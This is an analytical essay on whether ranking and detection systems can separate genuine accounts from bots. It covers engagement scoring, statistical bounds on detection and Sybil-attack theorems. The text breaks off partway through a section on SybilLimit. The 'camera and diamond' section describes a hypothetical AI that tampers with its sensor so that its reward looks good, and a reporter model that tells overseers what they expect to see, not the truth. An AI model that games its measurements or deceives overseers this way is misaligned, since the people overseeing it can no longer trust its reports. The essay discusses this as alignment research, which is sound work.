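# Can an Optimisation Target Tell Genuine Accounts from Automated Ones?

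## What authenticity means and what a platform can observe

Social media platforms, online shops and advertising networks decide what to show, and often whom to pay, by computing scores from recorded behaviour. Clicks, likes, posts, follows and their timing are all observable signals, and the score a system is designed to maximise is its objective, or optimisation target. Most operators also want the behaviour to be authentic, which broadly means that an account or action is what it presents itself to be. Automated accounts, or bots, make authenticity harder to judge because the software that chooses or carries out their actions can produce the same signals as a person. AI agents, which use a language model to decide on actions and carry them out, for example in a web browser, extend this problem from social media to ordinary websites.

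Suppose a person runs one account on a platform and a script runs another, and over a month both log in at the same times, read the same posts, like the same forty and write the same six replies. Let x be the log of everything the platform recorded about an account, and let f be any rule that turns a log into a number. Because the two logs are equal, f(x) is the same for both accounts, whether f is a simple sum, a neural network or a purpose-built bot detector. A ranking system that rewards one account therefore rewards the other by the same amount. The platform can tell the accounts apart only if their logs differ or someone supplies a fact from outside the logs. Real logs seldom coincide like this, and finding how close two logs must be before detection fails requires a proof.

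### From predicted clicks to a score

The core ranking model of most social platforms is a weighted average of predicted engagement rates, according to Cunningham (2023), in *Ranking by Engagement*. The platform gathers candidate posts, and a learned model predicts how likely this viewer is to like, reply to or share each one. The platform then multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds up the results:

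S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ

Here p is the predicted probability of an action and w is the value the platform assigns to that action. For watch time, p is replaced by an expected number of seconds. *Choosing the Right Weights* (Milli, Pierson and Garg, 2023) reproduces a leaked TikTok formula of this form, with terms for likes, comments, plays and playing time. *Baseline and Incremental* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the same sum for Instagram's feed, but adds that the deployed version also multiplies some groups of terms. For X, formerly Twitter, the weights are public. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) lists 13.5 for a reply, 1 for a repost and 0.5 for a like in the 2023 code, and reports that X cut the reply weight to 5 in August 2026. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, the commentator Mick puts the weight of a like at 0.708 in the December 2026 release.

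The weights apply to predictions, not counts. The blog post *A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains this at length in response to people who thought one report cancelled 468 likes. A bot's like therefore affects the score only if it changes a prediction, which it often will. Cunningham says the most important predictors in many cases are the viewer's own past engagement with similar content and other users' rate of engagement with the item. Automated likes count directly towards the second.

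Suppose, for simplicity, that a platform predicts a new viewer's behaviour only from a post's record so far, and that it uses X's August 2026 weights for likes and replies. The post has had 1,000 viewers, 40 likes and 4 replies. The predicted probabilities of a like and a reply are therefore 0.04 and 0.004, and the score is 0.5 × 0.04 + 5 × 0.004 = 0.04. If 60 more of those viewers like the post, the predicted probability of a like rises to 0.10 and the score to 0.07. The score rises by the same amount whether those 60 likes come from people who enjoyed the post or from scripted accounts.

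Six extra replies would have had the same effect as the sixty likes. Li and Gao call this property engagement fungibility, meaning that in a weighted sum, more of one predicted action can always make up for less of another at a fixed rate. They are concerned about misinformation that draws quick reactions and little discussion, but the property also helps anyone buying fake engagement, who can pick whichever signal is cheapest to fake per point of score.

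Real ranking systems use far more than a post's like rate. The model in X's 2023 code used several thousand features, and Cunningham includes spam classifiers among the hundreds of adjustments that platforms make around the core formula. Sixty likes from accounts with odd histories could therefore count for less than sixty from ordinary ones. But the platform computes that discount from recorded signals, so it works only to the extent that scripted accounts' records differ from people's.

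Designers can also shift weight towards actions that are hard to fake, a quality Milli and colleagues call strategy-robustness. In their model, it raises the welfare of content producers but has no effect on users. This is because the model has two producers who find manipulation equally hard, so they put in equal effort at equilibrium and their efforts cancel. I doubt that users would still be unaffected in the case of fake accounts, where one producer buys likes and a more scrupulous rival does not.

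### Five meanings of "authentic"

Platform rules use the word for at least five different properties, and the same company may appeal to several of them.

One meaning of authenticity is that a human is acting. In July 2026 Nikita Bier, X's head of product, announced the removal of 42,000 accounts that used chatbots to automate replies. Search Engine Journal reported that Bier objected to engagement "without a human in the loop". In February, according to PiunikaWeb, he had warned that X might suspend accounts with no human tapping on the screen. Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, quoted in Slashdot's *Reddit Takes On Bots With 'Human Verification' Requirements* (2026), wants to confirm that there is a person behind an account without learning who it is. This is a weaker requirement, because the person behind an account can leave every action to software.

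Authenticity can also mean that each person has only one account and shares it with no one. This matters when a platform counts accounts as if they were people, as in a poll. Meta's *Authentic Identity Representation* limits each person on Facebook to one account, under their everyday name, and forbids shared accounts. X's *Authenticity* (2025) lets a user run up to ten accounts for different purposes, so someone with ten hobby accounts on X would break Facebook's rules by doing the same there.

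A third meaning is honesty about who controls the account. Meta's *Inauthentic Behavior* is mainly about this. It prohibits networks of accounts under common control that deceive people about the speaker's identity or origin, regardless of content. An earlier version also covered deception about how popular something was. In this sense, automation doesn't make an account inauthentic if the operator declares it. Reddit began putting an [App] label on the profiles of permitted automated accounts on 31 March 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026).

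Another property is sincerity, meaning that the action expresses a real opinion or interest. X's ban on paying for or trading likes, follows and poll votes protects sincerity, even when people do all the clicking. Sincerity is hard to infer from a log even when nobody is cheating. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Taxonomy of User Signals* (2025) classes likes, comments, shares and follows as ambiguous, because people comment on things they dislike and follow accounts they disapprove of to monitor them.

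The last is independence, which means that the account acts on its own judgement rather than coordinating with others. A vote count depends on this because a hundred likes that follow from one instruction carry roughly as much information as one. Yet X expressly allows people to coordinate in support of a cause, provided they do so authentically. A campaign group whose members all repost the same appeal is not independent, even though it is honest, human and sincere.

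Four cases show how much the meanings of authenticity differ. The commenter is assumed to be a real person with one account who does not disclose the payment.

| | Declared weather bot | Paid human commenter | Person posting AI-drafted text | AI agent shopping for its owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A human is acting | No | Yes | Yes, though software wrote the words | No for the clicks, yes for the request |
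| One person, one account | Not necessarily | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Honest about control | Yes | No | Yes | Disputed |
| Real opinion or interest | Has none to express | Not reliably | Yes, if the person agrees with the text | Yes in the purchase, not in every page view |
| Independent of others | Yes, unless it has sister bots | No, it follows the client's brief | Yes | Largely |

The weather bot passes the test of honesty but not that of human action. X's developer rules permit it if it carries an "Automated" label, names its operator and links to a human-managed account. They also permit separate bots for separate cities. The same rules ban all automated likes, which keeps declared bots out of at least one of the signals the ranking formula uses.

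The paid commenter is close to the reverse. They would solve any puzzle and confirm any phone number the platform demanded, so stricter checks that a user is human would not stop them. Someone who posts AI-drafted text and stands by it can be authentic in all five senses, but a detector trained to recognise machine-written prose might still flag the account. Whether that is a mistake depends on whether the platform cares about who wrote the words or whose opinion they express.

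A dispute over a shopping agent has already reached court. The AI company Perplexity makes a browser called Comet, whose assistant can log in to a user's Amazon account and buy things. Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves, for instance through the user-agent string, a line of text that a browser sends with each request. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026) reports that Perplexity declined to use a string that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant. Amazon sued in November 2025, alleging that it could not distinguish Comet's activity from a human user's, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). Amazon won a preliminary injunction in March 2026, but Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) reports that an appeals court vacated it on 4 August and sent the case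 back.

The court decided the appeal by finding that the user, not Perplexity, "accesses" a computer under an anti-hacking statute. EFF, a digital rights group that had filed a brief in the case, called this legally and technically correct. The ruling does not decide whether the visit is authentic in any other sense. According to EMARKETER's *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites*, Amazon also argued that agent traffic forces it to filter advertising impressions before it charges advertisers. Advertisers pay for human attention, which an agent comparing kettles does not provide, even if its owner does want a kettle.

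### Who sees which signals

Whether two logs look the same depends on who is reading them. Other users see the least. They see only the profile, the posts and their timestamps, public counts and any label on the account, so they can notice that an account replies within seconds at all hours but not where it logs in from.

Outside researchers can collect the same public material in bulk, but X's developer rules forbid scraping and cap redistribution at 1.5 million post identifiers in thirty days, with separate provisions for research under the EU's Digital Services Act. That law lets vetted researchers request non-public data they need to assess systemic risks. X's published source code is of limited help. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traced the 2025 release, about 615,000 lines, backwards from the finished timeline to the components that feed it. It found 13 points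 at which the running system depends on a model, service, list or setting missing from the release. The parts that filter and rank posts were among the hardest to inspect. For example, an outsider can see that X's language model, Grok, annotates each post, but not how it produces the annotations. X has since published its ranking weights, but the models remain closed.

The platform can observe the most about an account. According to a copy of X's documentation from May 2026, the ranking pipeline loads the viewer's network address, the graph of mutual follows and the history of posts already served. Platforms can also record the device, the login history and, in a browser, pointer movements. Two accounts that look identical to a researcher may differ clearly in this data, for example because one shares a network address with four hundred others. A platform can also request more information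 from the account holder. X locks suspicious accounts until the holder supplies a phone number or solves a puzzle.

Even this fuller record describes only machines and connections. It does not directly show whether someone was paid elsewhere, whether friends had an agreement, or why a user liked a post. Amazon had the platform's view of Comet and still alleged that it could not tell the difference, but this is a litigant's claim about one product, not a measurement.

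### How to score a detector

To measure how well a detector works, a researcher needs ground truth, which is knowledge of which accounts are automated that does not come from the detector itself. A removal total such as Bier's figure of 42,000 accounts is not ground truth, because it does not show how many of the removed accounts belonged to people or how many chatbots X missed.

Precision is the share of flagged accounts that are bots, and recall is the share of bots that the detector flags. Raising one usually lowers the other, and platforms balance them differently in different parts of their service. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* describes a spam filter on X designed for high recall when the feed recommends strangers' posts, where hiding an innocent post does little harm. X drops this check for authors the viewer follows. Errors do more harm when the penalty is suspension. Roboin's *A summary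 of the X account ban wave in March 2026* (2026) cites Bier as saying that a new X spam filter classified some legitimate accounts as spam for about twelve hours that month.

Precision also depends on the base rate, the share of all accounts that are automated. A detector might catch 90% of bots and wrongly flag 5% of humans. Among 10,000 accounts with a base rate of 5%, it flags 450 of the 500 bots and 475 of the 9,500 humans, for a precision of 49%. At a base rate of 1%, the same detector flags 90 bots and 495 humans, and its precision falls to 15%. A precision figure from a test set that is half bots is therefore a poor guide to precision on a platform where bots are rare.

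The area under the curve (AUC) avoids this dependence. It is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen bot a higher score than a randomly chosen human, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means chance. Because AUC does not account for the base rate, a detector with a high AUC can still flag mostly humans. If a population consists entirely of bot-human pairs with identical logs, like the two accounts described earlier, every detector that uses only the logs has an AUC of exactly 0.5.

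## Why behaviour alone may not reveal who is acting

Two accounts with identical logs must get the same score, but a platform compares millions of accounts whose logs all differ. Bots can go unnoticed without copying any particular person if they produce each kind of log about as often as people do. The argument is therefore about distributions, meaning how often each possible log occurs among genuine and automated accounts.

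### When the two distributions are equal

Let G be 1 for a genuine account and 0 for an automated one. "Genuine" here means that a human is acting, but the algebra is the same for other meanings of authenticity. Let X be everything the platform has recorded about an account, and let J(X) be any objective computed from that record. Let P_H and P_A be the distributions of X among genuine and automated accounts, respectively.

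Suppose P_H and P_A are equal, so that logs from people and bots have the same distribution. Since J(X) depends only on the log X, it exceeds any threshold t equally often in both groups. J(X) therefore has the same distribution in both groups, and a scheme that pays accounts according to J will on average pay a bot as much as a person.

Bayes' rule leads to the same place. If π is the base rate, the probability that an account with log x is automated is

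P(G = 0 | x) = πP_A(x) / [πP_A(x) + (1 − π)P_H(x)]

If automated and human accounts are equally likely to produce any given behaviour x, then P_A(x) equals P_H(x). The two terms cancel in Bayes' rule, and the probability that an account is automated stays at the base rate, π. With a base rate of 5%, the platform would give every account a 5% probability of being a bot, however long it had observed the account.

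Similar proofs appear in neighbouring fields. *SIFT* (2026), which is about checking whether a language model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer, proves that a detector must give the same score to two mechanisms that respond identically to every test the detector uses. He and Yu (2026), in *The Situated Identity Test*, consider an AI agent that has to answer as a particular person but has only a profile that fits m people with different pasts. The agent answers the same way whichever past is the right one, so on questions that separate those pasts, its answers are valid at most 1/m of the time on average. The same counting applies to whether an account is honest about who controls it. If m operators are equally likely beforehand and equally likely to produce a given log, nobody can name the right one from that log more than 1/m of the time.

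### When they partly overlap

In practice the two distributions will usually differ somewhat. Total variation distance (TV) measures by how much:

TV = ½ Σ |P_H(x) − P_A(x)|

The sum runs over all possible logs. TV is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when no log could come from both groups. It also equals the largest difference, over all sets of logs, between the shares of the two groups whose logs fall in the set. In the following invented example, the platform records only when an account is active.

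| Type of log | People | Bots |
|---|---|---|
| Active in the daytime only | 50% | 30% |
| Active in the daytime and evening | 30% | 30% |
| Active around the clock | 20% | 40% |

TV here is ½ × (0.2 + 0 + 0.2) = 0.2. The platform's best rule is to flag accounts that are active around the clock, which catches 40% of bots and clears 80% of people. The balanced accuracy is the average of those two figures, 60%.

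The best possible balanced accuracy for telling two sources apart is (1 + TV)/2, where TV is the total variation distance between their distributions. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, derives this for essays written by people or by AI. The best rule picks the source more likely to have produced a text, and it is wrong whenever the text came from the other one. With equal numbers of texts from each source, the error rate is half the overlap between the distributions, or (1 − TV)/2. A better algorithm can approach this limit but not pass it.

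Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved a matching limit for the AUC:

AUC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2

A detector's recall can exceed its false positive rate by at most TV at any threshold. The curve of recall against false positive rate therefore rises at most TV above the diagonal that represents guessing, and the formula gives the largest possible area under it. For TV = 0.2, that area is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68. The theorem holds for any two distributions, so it applies to clicks and timestamps as well as text.

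The highest possible AUC is 0.68, but the best detector in the activity example reaches only 0.63. A detector would reach 0.68 if a fifth of bots did things no person does, a fifth of people did things no bot does, and the remaining bots and people behaved identically. The platform could then remove a fifth of the bots without affecting any genuine users. In the activity example it cannot remove any bots without also removing some people, although TV is the same in both cases.

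A platform that suspends accounts needs bots and people to behave very differently. It can catch 90% of bots while wrongly flagging 1% of people only if the total variation distance (TV) between the two groups' behaviour is at least 0.89. If TV is 0.2, it can catch at most 21% of bots with the same 1% limit. TV also limits how much more an objective can reward people than bots on average. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (Garland, 2026) uses the standard result that the average of any score between 0 and 1 differs between two groups by at most TV. If TV is 0.2, a scheme that pays each account between £0 and £10 can therefore pay people at most £2 more than bots on average.

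Sadasivan and colleagues also argue that detection will become harder, because more capable language models imitate human writing more closely and so reduce TV. The theorem does not establish this assumption. Their evidence for it comes from small artificial languages and from GPT-2 models of increasing size, with the vocabulary collapsed into five groups to make the calculation feasible. I would not extend the argument far to social media accounts, because platforms also record timing and device data that a better language model does not automatically disguise.

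### Adding up many observations

The usual reply is that a platform sees more than one action from an account. In *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) give the example of a suspected Twitter bot, from which a researcher can collect many posts. If each post carries a little evidence and the posts are independent, the total variation distance (TV) between human and bot collections approaches 1 as the collections grow. A survey, *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), likewise calls the impossibility result pessimistic because it ignores the number and length of the texts available.

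Suppose bots reply to posts within a minute 60% of the time and people do so 50% of the time. For one reply, TV is 0.1 and the best balanced accuracy is 55%. Over 100 independent replies, bots average 60 fast ones and people average 50, with a standard deviation of about five for each. Flagging every account with 56 or more fast replies catches about 82% of bots and clears about 86% of people, for a balanced accuracy of 84%. Over 400 replies, the averages are 240 and 200, the standard deviation is only about ten, and balanced accuracy reaches 98%.

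The difference between the counts grows in proportion to the number of replies, while the random variation grows only with the square root of that number. If δ is the TV for a single observation, about 1/δ² independent observations are therefore enough for fairly good detection. Chakraborty and colleagues also tested the idea on text generated by GPT-2. Giving a simple classifier two passages from the same source instead of one raised its AUC from 0.73 to 0.97.

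This is a strong reply, and it rules out any general claim that similar behaviour makes detection impossible. If 5% of accounts are bots, though, only about 24% of the accounts flagged after 100 replies would be bots, compared with about 72% of those flagged after 400.

### Where more data stops helping

The calculation assumes that all people have the same habits. Suppose instead that a tenth of people reply within a minute 60% of the time, as the bots do, and the rest do so slightly less than 50% of the time, which keeps the average for people at 50%. A single reply is as informative as before, but more replies only reveal an account's own rate, and the fast tenth of people have the same rate as the bots. Balanced accuracy therefore can't exceed 95%. Among 10,000 accounts with a base rate of 5%, a rule that catches all 500 bots also flags 950 people, so its precision is 34% even with unlimited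 data.

Garland makes the general point about student essays. An assessor doesn't know how a particular student writes, so they must compare AI output with many possible human distributions, some of which may be close to it. If 10% of students write within a total variation (TV) distance of 0.05 of AI output, a detector that catches 80% of AI essays must wrongly flag at least 0.10 × (0.80 − 0.05) = 7.5% of students' own essays on average. These inputs are illustrative, because nobody has measured either quantity directly.

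There is evidence that detectors mistake some people for machines. Schnell describes a 2023 experiment in which Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven text detectors on 91 essays by non-native English speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the essays as AI-generated. When the researchers asked ChatGPT to enrich the essays' vocabulary, the figure fell to 11.6%, apparently because the detectors treated predictable wording as a sign of AI. But Schnell also cites a study of Graduate Record Examination essays, in which purpose-built detectors separated human writing from ChatGPT's almost perfectly and showed no bias against non-native speakers. The overlap between people and machines therefore depends on the people, the machines and the task involved.

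Actions by one account are also rarely independent. Someone might quickly answer twenty notifications in one sitting, then ignore the next twenty for hours. If both people and bots replied in such blocks, 100 replies would provide only as much information as five independent ones, and balanced accuracy would fall from 84% to 59%. Chakraborty and colleagues extend their theorem to dependent samples, where detection requires more data but is still possible.

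Operators can also adapt, which is a more serious difficulty. An operator who learns that people reply within a minute half the time can slow the bots down to match. The platform then cannot use reply speed to tell bots from people, however many replies it records. Even a partial slowdown increases the number of replies the platform needs. If the bots' rate falls from 60% to 55%, the platform needs 400 replies to reach the accuracy that 100 gave before. At 51%, it needs about 10,000.

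In *On the Indistinguishability of Human v/s AI Generated Text*, Ponde, Das and colleagues (2026) argue that the guarantee of detection from many samples assumes that the distributions of human and AI text stay fixed, but an adversary with examples of human writing can make AI text more like it. Their convergence proofs depend on assumptions about how human writing varies, so the proofs do not show that every real adversary would succeed. In experiments by Sadasivan and colleagues, repeated automatic paraphrasing cut one watermark detector's recall from 99.3% to 9.7% at a 1% false positive rate. Chakraborty and colleagues found a smaller loss of about 15% with a different paraphraser and detector, and longer texts still made detection easier.

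Operators can also spread their work over many accounts. If one account makes 400 replies, the platform can identify it with 98% accuracy, but if a hundred accounts make four replies each, accuracy falls to 58% per account. To recover the lost accuracy, the platform must work out which accounts belong together and pool their records.

*SwarmReconGuard* (Tavakkoli, Mohsenzadegan and Kyamakya, 2026) tested pooling in a simulation. Scripts used up to 10,000 identities, each making three requests, to map the contents of a mock city service. A detector trained on two patterns of attack caught every run that used them, with no false alarms, but only 3% of runs that used five unfamiliar patterns. Another method added up weak evidence across identities as requests arrived. It caught 86% of attacks with 10,000 identities but was ineffective with 100 or fewer. These alarms applied to the whole stream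 of traffic, so they could warn of an attack but not show which identities were responsible. The detectors also received the start and end of each trial, which a live service would have to work out for itself.

### Rewarding a signal changes who produces it

So far we have assumed a fixed number of bots, but a ranking or payment scheme gives people a reason to create more. Economists and AI researchers call this problem Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as a collapse, caused by optimisation, of the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy. In the adversarial form, someone with different goals from whoever chose the proxy causes the collapse.

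Their best-known example is the cobra effect. The British authorities in colonial India supposedly paid a bounty for dead cobras, and some people bred cobras to collect it. Before the bounty, a dead cobra usually meant one fewer wild snake. People could already have bred cobras to kill them, but nobody had a reason to until the authorities paid for dead ones.

Automated replies are a similar alternative source of engagement. Suppose a post attracts 1,000 replies, 950 of them from people, so a reply has a 95% chance of being genuine. The platform then gives replies more weight in its ranking, and operators add 900 automated ones. The chance that a reply is genuine falls to 50% because the base rate has changed, even if human and automated replies differ as much as before. The reward also gives operators more reason to disguise their bots, which may reduce the TV between human and automated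 replies. A detector trained before the change learned from bots that were less likely to be disguised, so its test results may overstate how well it works now.

Manheim and Garrabrant also describe a case that doesn't depend on the platform offering an incentive. Suppose a ranking system meant to find useful posts accidentally ranks provocative ones highly too. A spammer who notices this can put links only in the most provocative posts. Even if links had no connection with high scores before, they will now be common among the posts the platform promotes.

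*Goodhart Taxonomy*, Garrabrant's earlier post on the subject, suggests keeping the measure secret as a limited remedy. X has published its ranking weights, so it can no longer use this remedy for them. A platform can keep its spam filters private, but operators can still learn something about them by seeing which of their accounts avoid removal. Secrecy therefore protects the filters only temporarily, and how long it does so depends partly on how much imitation costs.

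### The camera and the diamond

Researchers in AI alignment, which is about making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, have studied a closely related problem. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. It predicts what a camera would show after each of many possible plans, then carries out the plan whose predicted video looks best to a human. Some plans stop thieves. Others let a thief take the diamond but tamper with the camera so that the diamond still seems to be there.

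If the two videos are identical, any reward computed from them is the same for both plans. The diamond corresponds to genuine activity, the video to the platform's log, and the tampered camera to a bot that produces the right log. In both cases, the designers want something in the world but reward a record of it.

An obvious response is to install more sensors. Christiano and colleagues think this is sensible but doubt that it would work against sufficiently sophisticated plans. A later post by the Alignment Research Center considers using AI to help design sensors or experiments that would expose tampering, but gives counterexamples. However, *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) suggests that several related measurements may fit together differently when someone has faked them, whereas a single yes-or-no reading has no such structure to examine. This is speculative, as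 the paper acknowledges, but it has a parallel in the mathematics of detection, where adding a signal to the record can never reduce TV and may reveal inconsistencies. For example, a bot might easily supply a like but find it harder to supply a matching history of reading, return visits and friendships.

The vault example also shows why training a detector on human judgements may fail. Christiano and colleagues consider training a second model, which they call a reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People supply the correct answers in cases simple enough for them to understand. One possible reporter translates what the AI has worked out about the vault, while another predicts what a human would conclude from the video. The two disagree only when tampering is good enough to fool people. If the humans make no mistakes in the training cases, both reporters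 give the same answers there, so the training data alone cannot distinguish the honest one from the other.

A bot detector trained on human reviewers' verdicts may learn to recognise automation, or it may learn to recognise accounts that look automated to reviewers. These two rules give the same answers on all the training examples if the reviewers judged those correctly, but different answers on bots that reviewers would miss.

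However, the researchers have one advantage over a platform. Their AI must represent the tampering somewhere in its internal calculations to predict what a tampered camera will show, so the missing fact is inside the system and the researchers need a way to extract it. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* explores how to do this by distinguishing predictions that the diamond will stay from predictions that someone will fake its presence. By contrast, a fact that a platform needs, such as an outside payment, may never enter its computers.

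### When "cannot separate" is true

No objective can separate genuine accounts from automated ones if the platform's complete record, including combinations of signals and links between accounts, has the same distribution for both. Bots could match people's reply speeds and waking hours separately and still be detectable because they reply fastest at four in the morning. Matching distributions on a few public features therefore don't show that the complete record matches when the platform records much more. A detector's failure doesn't show this either because, as Garland notes, a classifier that cannot distinguish two groups may just be a poor one.

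A weaker version of the claim applies when the distributions differ slightly and data are limited. Suppose a yes-or-no signal occurs about half the time, its rate differs by δ between people and bots, and each account provides n independent observations. Balanced accuracy then depends on nδ². It is about 62% when nδ² is 0.1, 84% when it is 1, and 98% when it is 4, so "cannot separate" is a fair summary of the first case but not the last. These figures assume that the habits of people and bots stay fixed and that no group of people shares the bots' rate.

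The claim also applies only to a particular record. Schnell contrasts a detector that reads a finished essay with the interrogator in Alan Turing's imitation game, who can choose each question after hearing the previous answer. A good question makes people and machines respond differently, which increases TV. The same bounds apply to the larger record, but they may allow much higher accuracy. A platform can also set a task, ask for a credential or use a signal whose relation to authenticity it already knows from outside the data. One well-chosen request may make it easy to tell apart two groups whose past clicks were indistinguishable.

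The argument so far is statistical and concerns how much evidence a record contains. People who are paid to click raise a separate problem of definition. A human physically makes each of their clicks, so a perfect detector of automation should pass them even if the platform wanted sincere interest.

Schnell writes the full history of a text as Z and its label as Y = g(Z), where g is the rule that decides which histories count as AI-written. A detector can predict Y very accurately even if g has little to do with what its user wants to know. For a paid click, Z includes the payment and the instructions, and g depends on whether the platform cares about the clicker being human, sincere or independent.

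Better sensors might disprove the statistical claim, for instance if a phone's motion data showed that no one was holding it, but they would not change what the platform means by "genuine". Paid clicks may still be detectable, because a payment can leave a bank record and a hundred workers following the same instructions may like the same unrelated products within an hour.

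## What theorems about fake identities require from outside

One person who controls a hundred accounts can give a post a hundred likes, even if each account's log looks ordinary. Computer scientists call this a Sybil attack, in which one party presents many identities as if they belonged to separate parties. It violates two of the meanings of authenticity (one account per person, and independence), whether software or a person does the clicking.

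Since 2002 researchers have proved several theorems about when a system can resist Sybil attacks. These theorems show what a system cannot work out from the accounts alone and which outside facts would be enough.

### Proving that two accounts are two people

*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) considers a network of computers with no central authority, where honest participants present one identity each and attackers present as many as they can. The model favours the defenders, because every message arrives and nobody can block anyone else's. Even so, two identities can directly prove that they are different parties only by doing something that one party could not do alone. For example, the system can send each identity a random number and ask for two more, chosen so that a scrambling function applied to all three gives a result ending in a set number of zeros. Finding those two numbers takes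 many guesses, though the system can check them in one step.

Let ρ be the ratio of an attacker's resources to those of the weakest computer that the system wants to admit. Douceur proves that the attacker can present ρ identities. Suppose the system grants an identity for each puzzle solved within one minute, and the slowest phone needs the full minute to solve one. If the attacker's server is 400 times as fast, it solves 400 puzzles in that time and gains 400 identities. A harder puzzle doesn't help because it slows both machines equally. The system can reduce the attacker's advantage only by turning away people with slow phones.

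This limit also holds only if the system tests everyone at once. If people can join whenever they like, even the slow phone can solve a puzzle a minute and collect 1,440 identities a day, and Douceur shows that the total has no upper bound. Storage is a partial exception, because the system can give each identity a large, unique file and check repeatedly that the file is still there. But this works only if the files fill most of a participant's disk, which leaves little room for anything else.

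Existing members could instead vouch for new ones. Suppose the system accepts anyone with q = 5 vouchers, and an attacker has three computers with eight times the minimum resources between them. Each computer may have some capacity left over that is too small for another puzzle, but the leftovers total less than three times the minimum. The computers can therefore solve at least five puzzles, and the five resulting identities can vouch for any number of others. In general, vouching fails if the attacker has at least q computers, or if their combined resources are at least q plus the number of computers, measured in multiples of the minimum. If q is raised to 50, the attacker has to buy more hardware only once, but every genuine newcomer has to find 50 sponsors.

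Members who vouch must also coordinate their tests. Suppose 10,000 honest members test newcomers at different times, and a newcomer still needs only five of them to vouch for it. An attacker with one slow phone can divide the members into 2,000 groups of five and present a different identity to each group in turn. Five members vouch for each identity, so all 2,000 are accepted.

Douceur concluded that a large system cannot realistically meet the conditions for doing without an authority: nearly equal resources, simultaneous tests and more vouchers than attackers. Many researchers accepted this. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* sorted 90 papers and found that about half either proposed certification or described the problem without solving it.

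A social media platform does have a central operator, who can coordinate tests. But running the platform does not reveal which accounts belong to the same person, and new users still arrive one at a time with very unequal resources. When the operator asks for a phone number, it relies on phone companies to keep numbers scarce. Douceur warned that systems often depend on such authorities without their designers realising it. Some of the systems he discussed identified computers partly by their internet addresses, and a proposed privacy feature would have removed much of the central control over who gets which address.

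### Scores that start from a trusted account

A system can also let everyone in but limit how much fake accounts count. Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof Reputation Mechanisms*, studied scores computed from a graph in which accounts endorse each other. They call a score symmetric if it depends only on the pattern of endorsements, not on which account is which. Follower counts are symmetric, and so is PageRank, Google's original method of ranking web pages by their links. Their main result, as set out in Loiseau's *Network Economics* (2016), is that under any symmetric score some account can improve its rank with fakes, unless the score rates everyone equally.

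Suppose accounts A, B and C each endorse D, and D endorses E. D has the highest score, and E's owner wants to match it. The owner registers five new accounts, A′ to E′, and recreates the original endorsements among them. The graph now has two identical halves, and swapping every account with its copy leaves it unchanged, so a symmetric scoring rule must give D′ the same score as D. E's owner controls D′ and therefore shares first place, although no honest account has endorsed any of the fakes. If the score counts endorsements, one more fake supporter puts D′ ahead by four to three.

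Now suppose the system trusts A and ranks the other accounts by how few steps they are from A. D is one step away and E is two, but no path leads from A to any of the copies. E can add thousands of fakes without changing this. A fake enters the ranking only if an account already reachable from A endorses it. E could endorse it, but the fake would then rank behind E.

Cheng and Friedman proved that some scores of this kind resist fakes. PathRank scores an account by its shortest path from the starting account, as in the example. Max-flow limits how much trust each endorsement can carry and measures how much can flow from the starting account to each other account. According to Loiseau, fakes cannot raise an attacker's score under either method, but they can improve its rank under max-flow. However, Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021) state in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work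 Systems* that max-flow protects rank too.

A small example supports Loiseau. Let the starting account S endorse V with capacity 1 and W with capacity 0.5, and let V endorse W with capacity 1. The flow to W is 1.5 and the flow to V is 1. V then splits into two accounts, one that keeps the endorsement from S and one that keeps the endorsement of W. The flow to W drops to 0.5, while the flow to V's first account is still 1, so that account now ranks above W. PathRank doesn't have this weakness, because V can lengthen W's shortest path only if V lies on it, and in that case V already ranks above W.

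Although no fake can score more than its owner under max-flow, Stannat and colleagues point out that many fakes can each score as much. An attacker with a score of 10 could put 100 fakes behind its own account and hold a combined score of about 1,000. This does little harm if a reader just wants the best account, but it is expensive for a platform that pays every account according to its score.

*Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to a market where AI agents buy online services, typically for about a cent. The data cover 66 million payments worth $6.1 million. If a market ranks sellers by number of customers, a seller can create fake customers and pay itself, losing only the transaction fees. Anduin instead starts from the sellers a buyer has already paid, finds their other customers, and looks at what those customers buy.

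Suppose a buyer has paid a known seller $10. To create a flow of $5 to their own new service, an attacker needs a fake customer to pay the known seller $5, which the attacker loses, and then pay the new service $5. This guarantee of a loss assumes that the attacker owns none of the sellers the buyer already uses. In simulated attacks on 813 buyers' recommendations, manipulating the best-performing version cost 20% of what those buyers spent, compared with 0.9% for a standard method based on similar customers. For 23.6% of buyers, that version also gave the top rank to the seller they chose next, compared with 3.7% for a ranking by number of customers.

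### Friendship networks and the Renren test

SybilGuard and its successor SybilLimit use friendships to decide which accounts to accept. *SybilLimit* (Yu, Gibbons and colleagues, 2008) assumes that an attacker can create any number of fake accounts and links between them, but that few links, called attack edges, connect fake accounts to honest ones.

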